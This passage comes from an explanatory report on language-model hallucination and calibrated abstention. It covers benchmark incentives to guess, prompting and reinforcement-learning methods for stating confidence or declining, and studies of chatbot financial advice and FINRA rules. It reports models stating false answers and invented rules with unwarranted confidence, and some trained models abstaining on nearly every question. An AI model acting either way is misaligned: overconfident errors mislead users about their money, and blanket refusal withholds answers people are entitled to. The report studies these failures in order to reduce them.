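3. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often a new question from the same source will concern a fact missing from the sample. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw.
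4. The model writes a date for these people anyway, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Its error rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%.

This happens even if the training text contains no mistakes. But the result applies only to a model that imitates its training text closely. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training could in principle remove the problem. Models have also often invented references, even though most publications are mentioned in several places, so facts that appear only once don't fully explain the errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

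The second part of the argument is that benchmark scoring rewards guessing. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their benchmark results, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". However unsure a model is, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

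Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the effect. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, despite making more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini is the newer model, so OpenAI was willing to release a model that abstained more and scored lower on this test. Kalai and colleagues show that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in released models results from that reward.

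### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* tests, in which each question includes its scoring rule. The model may be told that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 50%. Or it may be told that only right answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini is usually cautious, which lowers its accuracy, but with the second instruction it answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

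They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary test, this lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%, which might lead a developer to reject the method. With an open rubric and no penalty for errors, its accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. With a penalty of 1, its average score rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

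The first of these improvements is less impressive than it looks, because when there was no penalty the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The method also helped when errors were penalised but the question did not mention the penalty, raising Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Much of the benefit therefore comes from penalising errors, whether or not the model is told about the penalty. Stating the penalty makes the test fairer, since a model cannot adjust to a rule it has not been given.

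Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so an open-rubric test differs from ordinary use. Such a test also sorts replies into right, wrong and abstaining, with no category for replies such as "I would guess 1950" or "a rise has about a 56% chance".

### Changing only the prompt

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to state its confidence, tell it how many points each outcome is worth, and give it five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when *p* is above 70%.

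The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. After each abstention, the researchers asked the model for its best guess so they could count how many errors the abstentions prevented. They also compared the prompt with a simple cut-off that kept the same number of answers, those with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | Error rate with no special prompt | Answer rate with I-CALM | Error rate with I-CALM | Error rate with the cut-off |
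|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The prompt made answers more reliable in all three models, but the cut-off did slightly better for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues measure how well abstentions are targeted as the share of would-be errors that a model withholds minus the share of would-be right answers that it withholds. They report that the prompt improved on the cut-off by an average of 28.7%, with a gain of 78% for Llama, the weakest of the three models, a gain of 16% for Gemini and a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini.

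Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama only 0.2%. Asking for a confidence figure appears to reduce this excess caution. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini's answer rate fell from 56% to 25%.

The models did not use the payoffs to calculate when to abstain. In a further test on GPT-5 mini, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to above 99%, but the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the error rate to 28.5%. With that reward, abstaining always scores higher than answering, yet the model still answered many questions. A prompt like this can make a model more cautious, but the payoffs do not determine the error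 rate, so the developer has to measure it.

### Rewarding an honest number

*Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself. The model answers many questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, which encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy benchmarks do.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the score in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

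reward = *y* − (*y* − *q*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 99% | 0.9999 | −0.98 |

A confident error therefore incurs about four times the penalty of an error stated at 50% confidence, and a wrong answer that the model strongly doubted incurs almost none. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model maximises this by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating *q* = *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.21 if it states 99%. The correctness term is essential, because with the Brier penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0%.

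In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the RLCR reward from the threshold rule. They imagine users with every possible confidence threshold, each of whom sees the answer only if the stated confidence reaches their threshold. If every threshold is equally common, averaging a suitably scaled reward over these users gives exactly the RLCR formula. A model trained this way should therefore suit users with high thresholds as well as those with low ones.

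They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new reward raised the AUC of the model's stated confidence from 0.79 to 0.90 and cut its calibration error from 0.56 to 0.18. Accuracy did not fall; it was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% under ordinary training. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.71.

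The same model then answered SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.56 for the original model, so some of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over from mathematics. But its stated confidence was still far too high, with only 5.8% of its answers correct and a calibration error of 0.46. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. Their results support this for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, but a developer would need to recalibrate the percentages for each new kind of question.

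### Rewarding the decision to abstain

Using a model's calibrated confidence to decide whether to answer still requires a rule outside the model. Researchers have also tried to train models to make that decision themselves, using a threshold stated in the prompt. Wu and colleagues first tried this by drawing a random threshold *t* for each training question and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for an error. This failed, as the model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold and was too high even when the threshold was zero.

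*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. At a threshold of 0.9, wrong answers get −9 instead, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. In both cases, GRPO converts the rewards to 1 and −1. This removes the larger penalty, so the model cannot learn from it.

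Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the size of the penalty, and such groups were rare. He and colleagues therefore removed the division. A few errors at high thresholds then had enormous effects on training, so they multiplied all the rewards by (1 − *t*)ᵇ and raised *b* gradually from 0 to 1. By the end of training, a right answer earns 1 − *t* and an error loses *t*. This scaling does not change whether answering or abstaining is better, because it multiplies every reward for a question by the same positive number.

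After training on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-4B was tested on eight benchmarks. When the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, although its accuracy fell short of the 90% requested in the prompt.

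The training helped less on factual questions than it did on average. On a verified version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for ordinary training. The model abstained more often, but its answers were hardly more likely to be right. He and colleagues suggest that the training works better on mathematics because some problems are within a model's reach and others are not, while errors on these factual questions mostly reflect missing knowledge.

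Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a model 1 point for success, *c* for abstaining and 0 for an error, so it should answer when its chance of being right is above *c*. With standard training and *c* set to 0.4, a small Qwen model learned to abstain on every question. Early in training, a weak model succeeds less than 40% of the time, so abstaining earns more on average than answering. Once it abstains on nearly everything, it makes too few attempts to discover which questions it can solve.

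Their remedy is to maximise a different quantity for each question:

(1 − *c*) ln P(success) + *c* ln(1 − P(error)).

The logarithm gives more weight to successes when they are rare. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and the model succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise abstains. If its success rate rose to 2% and it still abstained the rest of the time, its average reward under the standard method would rise by only 0.006. The new quantity would rise by 0.6 × ln 2, or 0.42, so training would favor continued attempts much more strongly.

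Maximizing this quantity can conflict with the threshold rule. If a model has a fixed 10% chance of solving a problem and *c* is 0.8, the rule requires it to abstain every time, but the quantity is highest when it attempts the problem 22% of the time. The conflict may matter little in practice, because the method rewards attempts only on questions where at least one sampled answer succeeds.

Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model at five levels of caution, which the prompt describes in words such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. These figures imply that at most two-thirds of the answers given at that setting were right. The model was still somewhat too willing to answer, because abstaining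 earned a reward of 0.8 and it should therefore have answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right to maximize its reward.

The training also had some effect outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. This score combines the share of warranted abstentions that the model made with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. The standard instruction-trained version of a similar Qwen model scored 0.59.

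Commercial developers also train models to abstain. The bank model in *FinRAG-12B* was trained partly for calibrated refusal, and it said "I don't know" more often than the original model. Its maker sells banking software and has an interest in a good result, so an independent test would be more convincing. The model also addresses a somewhat different problem, since it should decline when a bank's documents do not contain the answer, even if it remembers the answer from training.

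### Whether the stated threshold has any effect

Moon found that a prompt's wording affected abstention far more than its confidence threshold did. In another test, models did not have to judge their own confidence, because the prompt gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold. Moon measured the response on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Twelve versions of small open models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but changing the threshold still had little effect on its decisions about ordinary questions.

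Moon also tried to train the behaviour into OLMo 3 7B with examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. When trained on four thresholds, the model correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with answer rates of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But both versions lost their caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the first version's answer rate rose from 1% to more than 90%.

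These experiments show that a model can appear to follow a threshold in one format and fail to follow it in another, so a developer should check a trained model with reworded prompts before relying on it to abstain. The experiments do not refute the results of He and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning and about 90 different thresholds.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* nevertheless found that confidence affects which questions a model declines. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recorded the confidence of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave the models the option to abstain. The recorded confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the question's wording or topic.

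The researchers found the signal that they strengthened and weakened in Gemma by comparing the model's activity on 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the groups reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Altering the signal affected abstention mainly by shifting probability between the abstention option and the real answers, rather than by changing how the model turned those probabilities into a choice.

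Together with Moon's results, this suggests that a model's confidence influences which questions it declines, and the prompt's wording largely determines how many. The numerical threshold has a smaller effect unless the model is trained to use it.

### From checkable answers to forecasts

Most of this training uses questions with one checkable answer. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem shows that the model made a mistake, but a forecast that an index has a 56% chance of rising can be the best possible forecast even if the index then falls.

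Part of a base-rate question has a checkable answer. For example, a developer can ask a model in what share of months an index rose between two dates, then check the reply against the records with code. The developer can also add training questions that no usable records can answer, and reward the model for saying so. The methods for factual questions should apply to this part with little change.

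An abstention reward with a threshold of 0.75 would teach a model to decline every monthly forecast of an index's direction, possibly withholding even the useful base rate. A Brier-type reward on the stated probability avoids this because it rewards the model for reporting a calibrated probability, even one as low as 56%.

A single outcome is very weak evidence of whether a stated probability was right. Suppose the true chance that an index rises in a given month is 55.7% and a model states 65%. Its Brier score is 0.074 better than if it had stated 55.7% when the index rises, and 0.112 worse when it falls. The average loss is 0.009, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 900 independent months, or 75 years. Where the correct probability is known, a developer can reward the model for stating that probability instead of scoring it against outcomes. The correct probabilities were known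 in the fine-tuning that reduced the extrapolation of trends in artificial series.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts training when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the true chance is again 55.7%, and half of a model's sampled forecasts say 60% while the other half say 70%. If the index rises, the 70% forecasts score better by 0.07. If it falls, the 60% forecasts score better by 0.13. On average the 60% forecasts score better, as they should, because they are closer to the true chance. But the division makes the two differences the same size, so training favours whichever forecast scores better more often. That is the 70% forecast, which scores better whenever the index rises, or 55.7% of the time. For the same reason, training would keep pushing the forecast towards 100%.

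In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this kind of overconfidence and showed that removing the division reduces it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also removed the division in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Its combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1 and better calibrated, though newer models have since overtaken o1. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on questions generated from news reports, which improved the models' calibration on forecasts and on other kinds of questions.

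Look-ahead bias can affect training as well as testing. If a model has memorized an outcome, it gets the highest reward by giving that outcome a probability of nearly 100%, and it may learn to be just as certain about events whose outcomes cannot have been in its training data. As with testing, the remedy is to use only events that occurred after the model's original training data end.

A proper scoring rule cannot correct for training data from an unusual period. A model trained only on the S&P 500's last 20 Julys would earn the highest reward by predicting an 80% chance of a rise, the share of those Julys in which the index rose, even if the longer record gave a better estimate.

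## Answering financial questions from the public

People already ask AI assistants about money, and many of their questions do not call for a forecast. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, surveyed about 1,000 American adults and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months. Respondents with experience of AI had asked most often about saving and investing, then budgeting. A good answer may need a tax rule or a savings plan instead of a probability, so an assistant has to identify the kind of question before it looks for a base rate.

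### How often the answers are complete and correct

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings in Britain. According to Mint, an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares research and reports for financial advisers) ran the test in July 2026, asking every model each question five times. An answer met the standard only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential.

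The table is based on the failure and pass rates reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). The overall figure covers 17 models because Saturn excluded one that its developer had retired.

| Models or questions | Answers that met the standard |
|---|---|
| All current models, all questions | 43% |
| Easiest questions | 54% |
| Hard questions with several parts | 12% |
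| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 18% |

A model can get most details right and still do badly under this standard. Suppose a question has eight essential points and a model includes each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will include all eight in only 43% of its answers. With 20 essential points, the figure falls to 12%. The 43% matches Saturn's results only by coincidence, since Saturn's questions will have varied in length. But "57% wrong" clearly overstates how often the models said something false.

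The types of error support this reading. In 37.1% of failures, the answer was incomplete in a way no other category covered, and in another 18.4% it left out a required figure, limit or deadline. The model invented a rule in 6.1% of failures and gave an out-of-date one in 2.3%. If these shares hold for the 17 current models, about one answer in 29 failed because the model invented a rule.

An omission can be as harmful as an invented rule. One free model advised paying off the debts with the highest interest rates first, without mentioning that in Britain unpaid rent or council tax can have much worse consequences than an expensive credit card. Another answer told a student that her loan repayments would stop if she left the country for good. According to CNews' *ИИ врет вам всегда* (2026), a mistake by Claude Haiku 4.5 about pension tax could have cost a saver an extra £17,500.

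The models rarely flagged uncertainty, and their wrong answers sounded as authoritative as their right ones. A saver therefore couldn't use a model's apparent confidence to decide which answers to check.

Saturn sells AI tools to more than 750 financial advice firms, so it benefits if the public distrusts general chatbots. The results also need a human comparison, since an adviser answering from memory might leave out some of the required points too. Which?, a British consumer organisation without that commercial interest, has also found faults. Asked about a council tax reduction, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion. In an answer about investing, Google's AI Overview cited a YouTube video promoting shares. Google objected that the report appeared to be based on just 15 queries.

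In a larger Which? test described by DIGIT, total scores ranged from 55% for Meta's AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. These scores can't confirm Saturn's 43%, because they combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and because the questions also covered law and health. But they make it less likely that Saturn's commercial interest explains all the errors it found.

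### What would happen to people who followed the advice

Choukhmane and colleagues asked whether a person who followed a model's advice for a lifetime would end up with sensible finances. They had their survey respondents write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22. For each year of each life, the simulation took these steps:

1. Pick a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status.
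2. Replace the figures in the prompt with those of the simulated person.
3. Send the prompt to GPT-5.2, and use a second model to turn the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. Draw that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and carry the results into the next year.

The advice was mostly sound. If people followed it, almost everyone over 30 would build up a sizeable savings buffer, and more than 99% of people would own shares. Most of the risky investments were in diversified funds, with only a few percent in single stocks, gold or cryptocurrency. The share of savings in stocks averaged about 65% and declined after age 45. About 83% of replies mentioned keeping accessible savings, such as an emergency fund, although only 6% of respondents had raised the subject. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

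The models did worse when circumstances changed. Simulated people who lost their jobs cut their spending too sharply even when they had savings, and those who retired spent too little of their wealth. A more detailed prompt, which gave the person's full finances and asked for professional advice, reduced these problems.

The model's advice led to about 5% more wealth at retirement when men wrote the prompts than when women did, largely because it recommended that women hold fewer shares. To find out why, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that did not give the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shareholdings came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the other third came from the model's response to the label.

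These results depend on people following the advice every year, which few would do. The researchers also judged the advice by a standard economic theory of saving over a lifetime, so they could not detect a mistake in the advice that is also in the theory.

The two studies are compatible because they test different knowledge. The advice to build an emergency fund and buy a cheap index fund appears in many books and stays good for decades, whereas the tax on a British pension withdrawal depends on exact limits, which governments change. An assistant can therefore rely on its training for broad habits, but it should look up anything with a threshold or a deadline.

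### How the same facts can lead to different advice

A correct probability does not guarantee consistent advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about money, health, careers and legal rights. In each, a person was considering an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome. One version of the prompt gave that chance, and another gave the chance of not achieving the good outcome, so a 60% chance in the first became a 40% chance in the second. The models had to advise the person by answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

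The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. Most changes were from "uncertain" to "no", or from "yes" to "uncertain", when the prompt emphasised the bad outcome. The overall rate of change ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% for GPT-5.

None of these scenarios has an official right answer, and "uncertain" may often be reasonable. But under the threshold rule, whether to commit to an answer should depend on the probability and the stakes, which were identical in both versions. In a smaller test, answers changed 34.2% of the time, and putting the odds into a standard form reduced this to 6.7%. An assistant can do the same by stating both probabilities, such as "74% for a gain and 26% for a loss", before considering what to recommend.

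Advice can also change because a person answers the same question differently. Advisers commonly ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but Bakshi, Bose and colleagues found in *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) that this question is an unreliable measure. In an American survey with four possible answers, 41% of people chose a different one when interviewers asked again two years later.

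The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 households from this survey. They described each household with its first answer and again with its second, keeping its age, income, wealth and other details the same. When the answer changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points on average.

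Some of that movement is legitimate, because people's attitudes do change, and the two interviews fell on either side of the 2008 financial crisis. But advice that moved only as far as the answer's reliability justified would be much steadier. The calculation resembles Kahneman and Tversky's correction for intuitive predictions:

estimated attitude = expected answer + λ × (actual answer − expected answer),

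where the expected answer is what the household's other details predict. The weight λ is (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²). Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, and *R*² is the share of the variation in answers that the other details explain. With the survey's values of 0.47 and 0.21, λ is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33. If a client's details suggest level 2 and the client answers 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is about 2.3.

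Discounting the answers in this way would have reduced the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3, assuming that each model's response to an answer described as very reliable reflects how much that model would let attitude affect a portfolio. But an adviser who does this without telling the client is overruling them. Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made some models' advice steadier, but it had a similar drawback, because the recommended share of stocks for people unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%.

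A clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, the swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client responded to the question by correcting the answer. When the client confirmed that the change was real, the models still responded to it. The script supplied the corrections, so we don't know how often real clients would notice that they had answered carelessly. An assistant could help them notice by showing how the answer affects its advice: "You chose low risk, so I suggested 30% in shares. If you had chosen average risk, I would have suggested about 50%."

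These swings are large because the models give the risk question so much weight. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this *heuristic collapse*, in which a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients, then fitted simple statistical models to see which client details predicted the portfolios. For most of the GPT models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income hardly mattered.

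They measure how concentrated the weights are by summing their squares. Ten equally important details would score 0.1, and a single decisive one would score 1. GPT-4o's allocations to shares scored 0.78, about the score if one detail carried 88% of the weight. The largest GPT-5.4 model weighted the details more evenly. Letting the models search the web reduced the concentration for some types of investment but not others, and made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

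Risk tolerance probably should matter more than most details, so a high score does not prove that the advice is bad. A high score becomes worrying when the dominant detail is also unreliable, as Bakshi and colleagues found. A saver who needs the money next year should hold few shares whatever their risk tolerance, and an assistant that neglects the date will recommend the wrong portfolio.

### Asking a chatbot to pick shares

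In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested chatbots on picking shares, perhaps the request the public would find most tempting. They work for Spain's securities regulator, but the views in the paper are their own. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the Ibex 35. They then simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

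The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The simple prompt asked only for scores. The structured prompt specified financial measures, such as price relative to earnings, and how to weight them. With the third, a person also reviewed the model's work and had it correct its mistakes.

| Prompt | Average monthly return above the index | Correct calls on whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
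| Simple | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured, with human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from simple prompts was indistinguishable from zero. This result is the most relevant to the public, since most people who ask for share tips will not supply a table of weights. With structured prompts, Gemini and Perplexity beat the index by a statistically significant margin, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not. With human review, all four beat it significantly, though DeepSeek did so only by a lenient standard of significance.

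The better results are promising, but ten months is a short test, and ChatGPT's monthly accuracy with the structured prompt ranged from 34% to 71%. Much of the success may also be due to the chosen measures, because a spreadsheet could apply the same weights without a language model. The human reviews sometimes continued after the first trading day, so the reviewers could have seen how prices had moved, although they used only earlier information. A fair test of accuracy would also need a better baseline than a coin toss, because more than half of the shares in an index can underperform it when a few large companies do very well.

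The mistakes that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recorded are a good argument for calculating with code. One model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire instead of those of Amadeus IT, the Spanish travel-technology firm. Another gave every bank a score of 0.85. In one case, a model lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 "to reflect uncertainty", but it had no method for the adjustment, so the new score was no better calibrated than the old one.

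### Duties of firms and norms for assistants

A US stockbroker could not freely send clients even the good forecasts from such a test. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American broker-dealers, states that "communications may not predict or project performance", as quoted in The Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026) adds that firms may not imply that past performance will recur. Firms must also be fair and balanced, have a sound basis for what they say, and consider who will read it.

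FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* covers private messages as well as advertising. It counts a written electronic message to 25 or fewer retail investors in a 30-day period as "correspondence", one of the three kinds of communication it regulates. A reply from a broker's own chatbot to a single customer therefore seems to count as correspondence.

The rule has long had three exceptions: hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles, certain investment analysis tools, and price targets in research reports. On 15 October 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a fourth, which allows projected performance and targeted returns under three conditions:

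- The firm has written policies to ensure that the projection is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its audience.
- It explains the assumptions behind the projection and the risks of relying on it.
- It keeps records of where the projection came from.

The exception is not yet in force. FINRA still has to announce the date, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. FINRA expects firms to use the exception mainly with institutions and other sophisticated investors, so it will not lead to forecasts for the general public. FINRA's February proposal also required a "reasonable basis" for the assumptions, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Meets the Marketing Rule—Mostly*. Mayer Brown does not list this requirement among the approved version's conditions, though firms must still evaluate the source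 of a projection.

The SEC's marketing rule already lets investment advisers registered with the SEC advertise projections and other hypothetical performance, subject to similar conditions on audience and disclosure. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns*, the marketing rule also covers some material that the FINRA exception omits, such as backtests, which show how a strategy would have performed in the past. A financial adviser quoted in The Daily Upside's *Broker-Dealers Can Finally Show Performance Projections* warns that a projection "can start to feel like a promise", especially when the number looks precise.

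British rules distinguish guidance, which broadly means explaining the options, from regulated advice, which means recommending a particular course to a particular person. Explaining how an index fund works is guidance, while telling someone to move their £10,000 into a named fund is advice. General chatbots mostly operate outside this system. Saturn's chief executive, Amal Jolly, said that AI financial advice was unregulated in September 2026, according to CNews. People who follow it therefore cannot claim the compensation available for bad advice from a human adviser. Jolly added that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, had begun to consider the problem.

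All these duties fall on firms and depend on who is speaking and to whom, whereas calibration is a standard for the forecast itself. A firm can meet the new FINRA conditions with a badly calibrated projection, because FINRA recommended no method of calculation. A broker's chatbot that said "the index rose in 74% of past years, so I put the chance of a rise next year at 74%" might break the rule even if the estimate was good. The broker's lawyers would probably allow the historical count, with a suitable warning, and delete the forecast.

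The developer of a general assistant is not usually a FINRA member, so Rule 2210 doesn't require it to make that deletion, although other laws may apply. An assistant that copies the broker's caution will refuse questions it could have answered well. A broker's chatbot that has to refuse should say that a rule prevents it from answering, so that customers don't conclude that no evidence exists.

### A broad index over the next year

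Suppose someone asks a general assistant whether the S&P 500 will be higher a year from now. It has a good base rate and could answer:

> Probably, but I'd put the chance of a loss at about 26%. American shares rose in 73 of the past 99 calendar years, or about 74%, counting 2026 as a gain. The long-run rate of gains is probably between 64% and 81%. Losses can be large, as in 2008, when the index fell by more than a third. Will you need this money within a year?

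This short version of the earlier answer template gives the chance of a loss as well as a gain, because Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that emphasising either one could influence what the assistant recommends next. It doesn't adjust the base rate for recent news, since few signals have a good enough record to justify that.

The answer does not give a flat "yes", which would score slightly below zero on average with a threshold of 0.75. A person with a 74% chance of a gain may still be unwise to buy shares with money they need for a house deposit next year, so the closing question could matter more to them than another percentage point of accuracy.

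The range from 64% to 81% is worth including here so that the person can see that the rate is uncertain even with a century of records, though some developers may prefer to leave it out to keep the answer short. If the person asks about ten years instead, the assistant should make a new count, because the chance of a gain rises with the horizon.

### A single share next week

For a question about whether one company's share price will rise next week, the assistant should give a range and decline to name a direction. The figures in this example are invented, for a share with a yearly volatility of about 30%:

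> I can't tell you whether the stock will rise or fall next week, because the odds are close to even. In four out of five weeks over the past five years, it stayed within about 5% of its price at the start of the week. But the company reports its results on Thursday, and in 9 of the last 20 weeks with results, the stock moved by more than 5%. If a sudden fall of 10% would be a problem for you, you might want to hold less of it.

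A yearly volatility of 30% corresponds to a weekly volatility of 30 / √52, or about 4.2%. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so the 80% range is about 5.3% either way. An assistant with access to prices should calculate the range from actual weekly price changes instead, because extreme changes in share prices are more common than in a normal distribution.

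Including the results date changes the reference class. Nine large moves in 20 weeks is a rate of 45%, with a 95% range of 26% to 66%. The exact rate is uncertain, but the whole range is above the usual 20%. An assistant that gave only the five-year range would make the coming week seem too safe.

Guessing whether a stock will rise or fall would look more helpful to a person who asked for a direction, but it would be no more likely to help them than declining to guess. Individual American stocks rose in only 48.4% of months, by Bessembinder's count, and simple prompts gave no reliable advantage in the Spanish test. Even without knowing which way the price will go, the person can use the size of a possible fall to decide how many shares to hold.

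### A newly launched token

If someone asks whether a cryptocurrency token that launched last week will be worth more in a month, the assistant should decline to forecast and explain what is missing:

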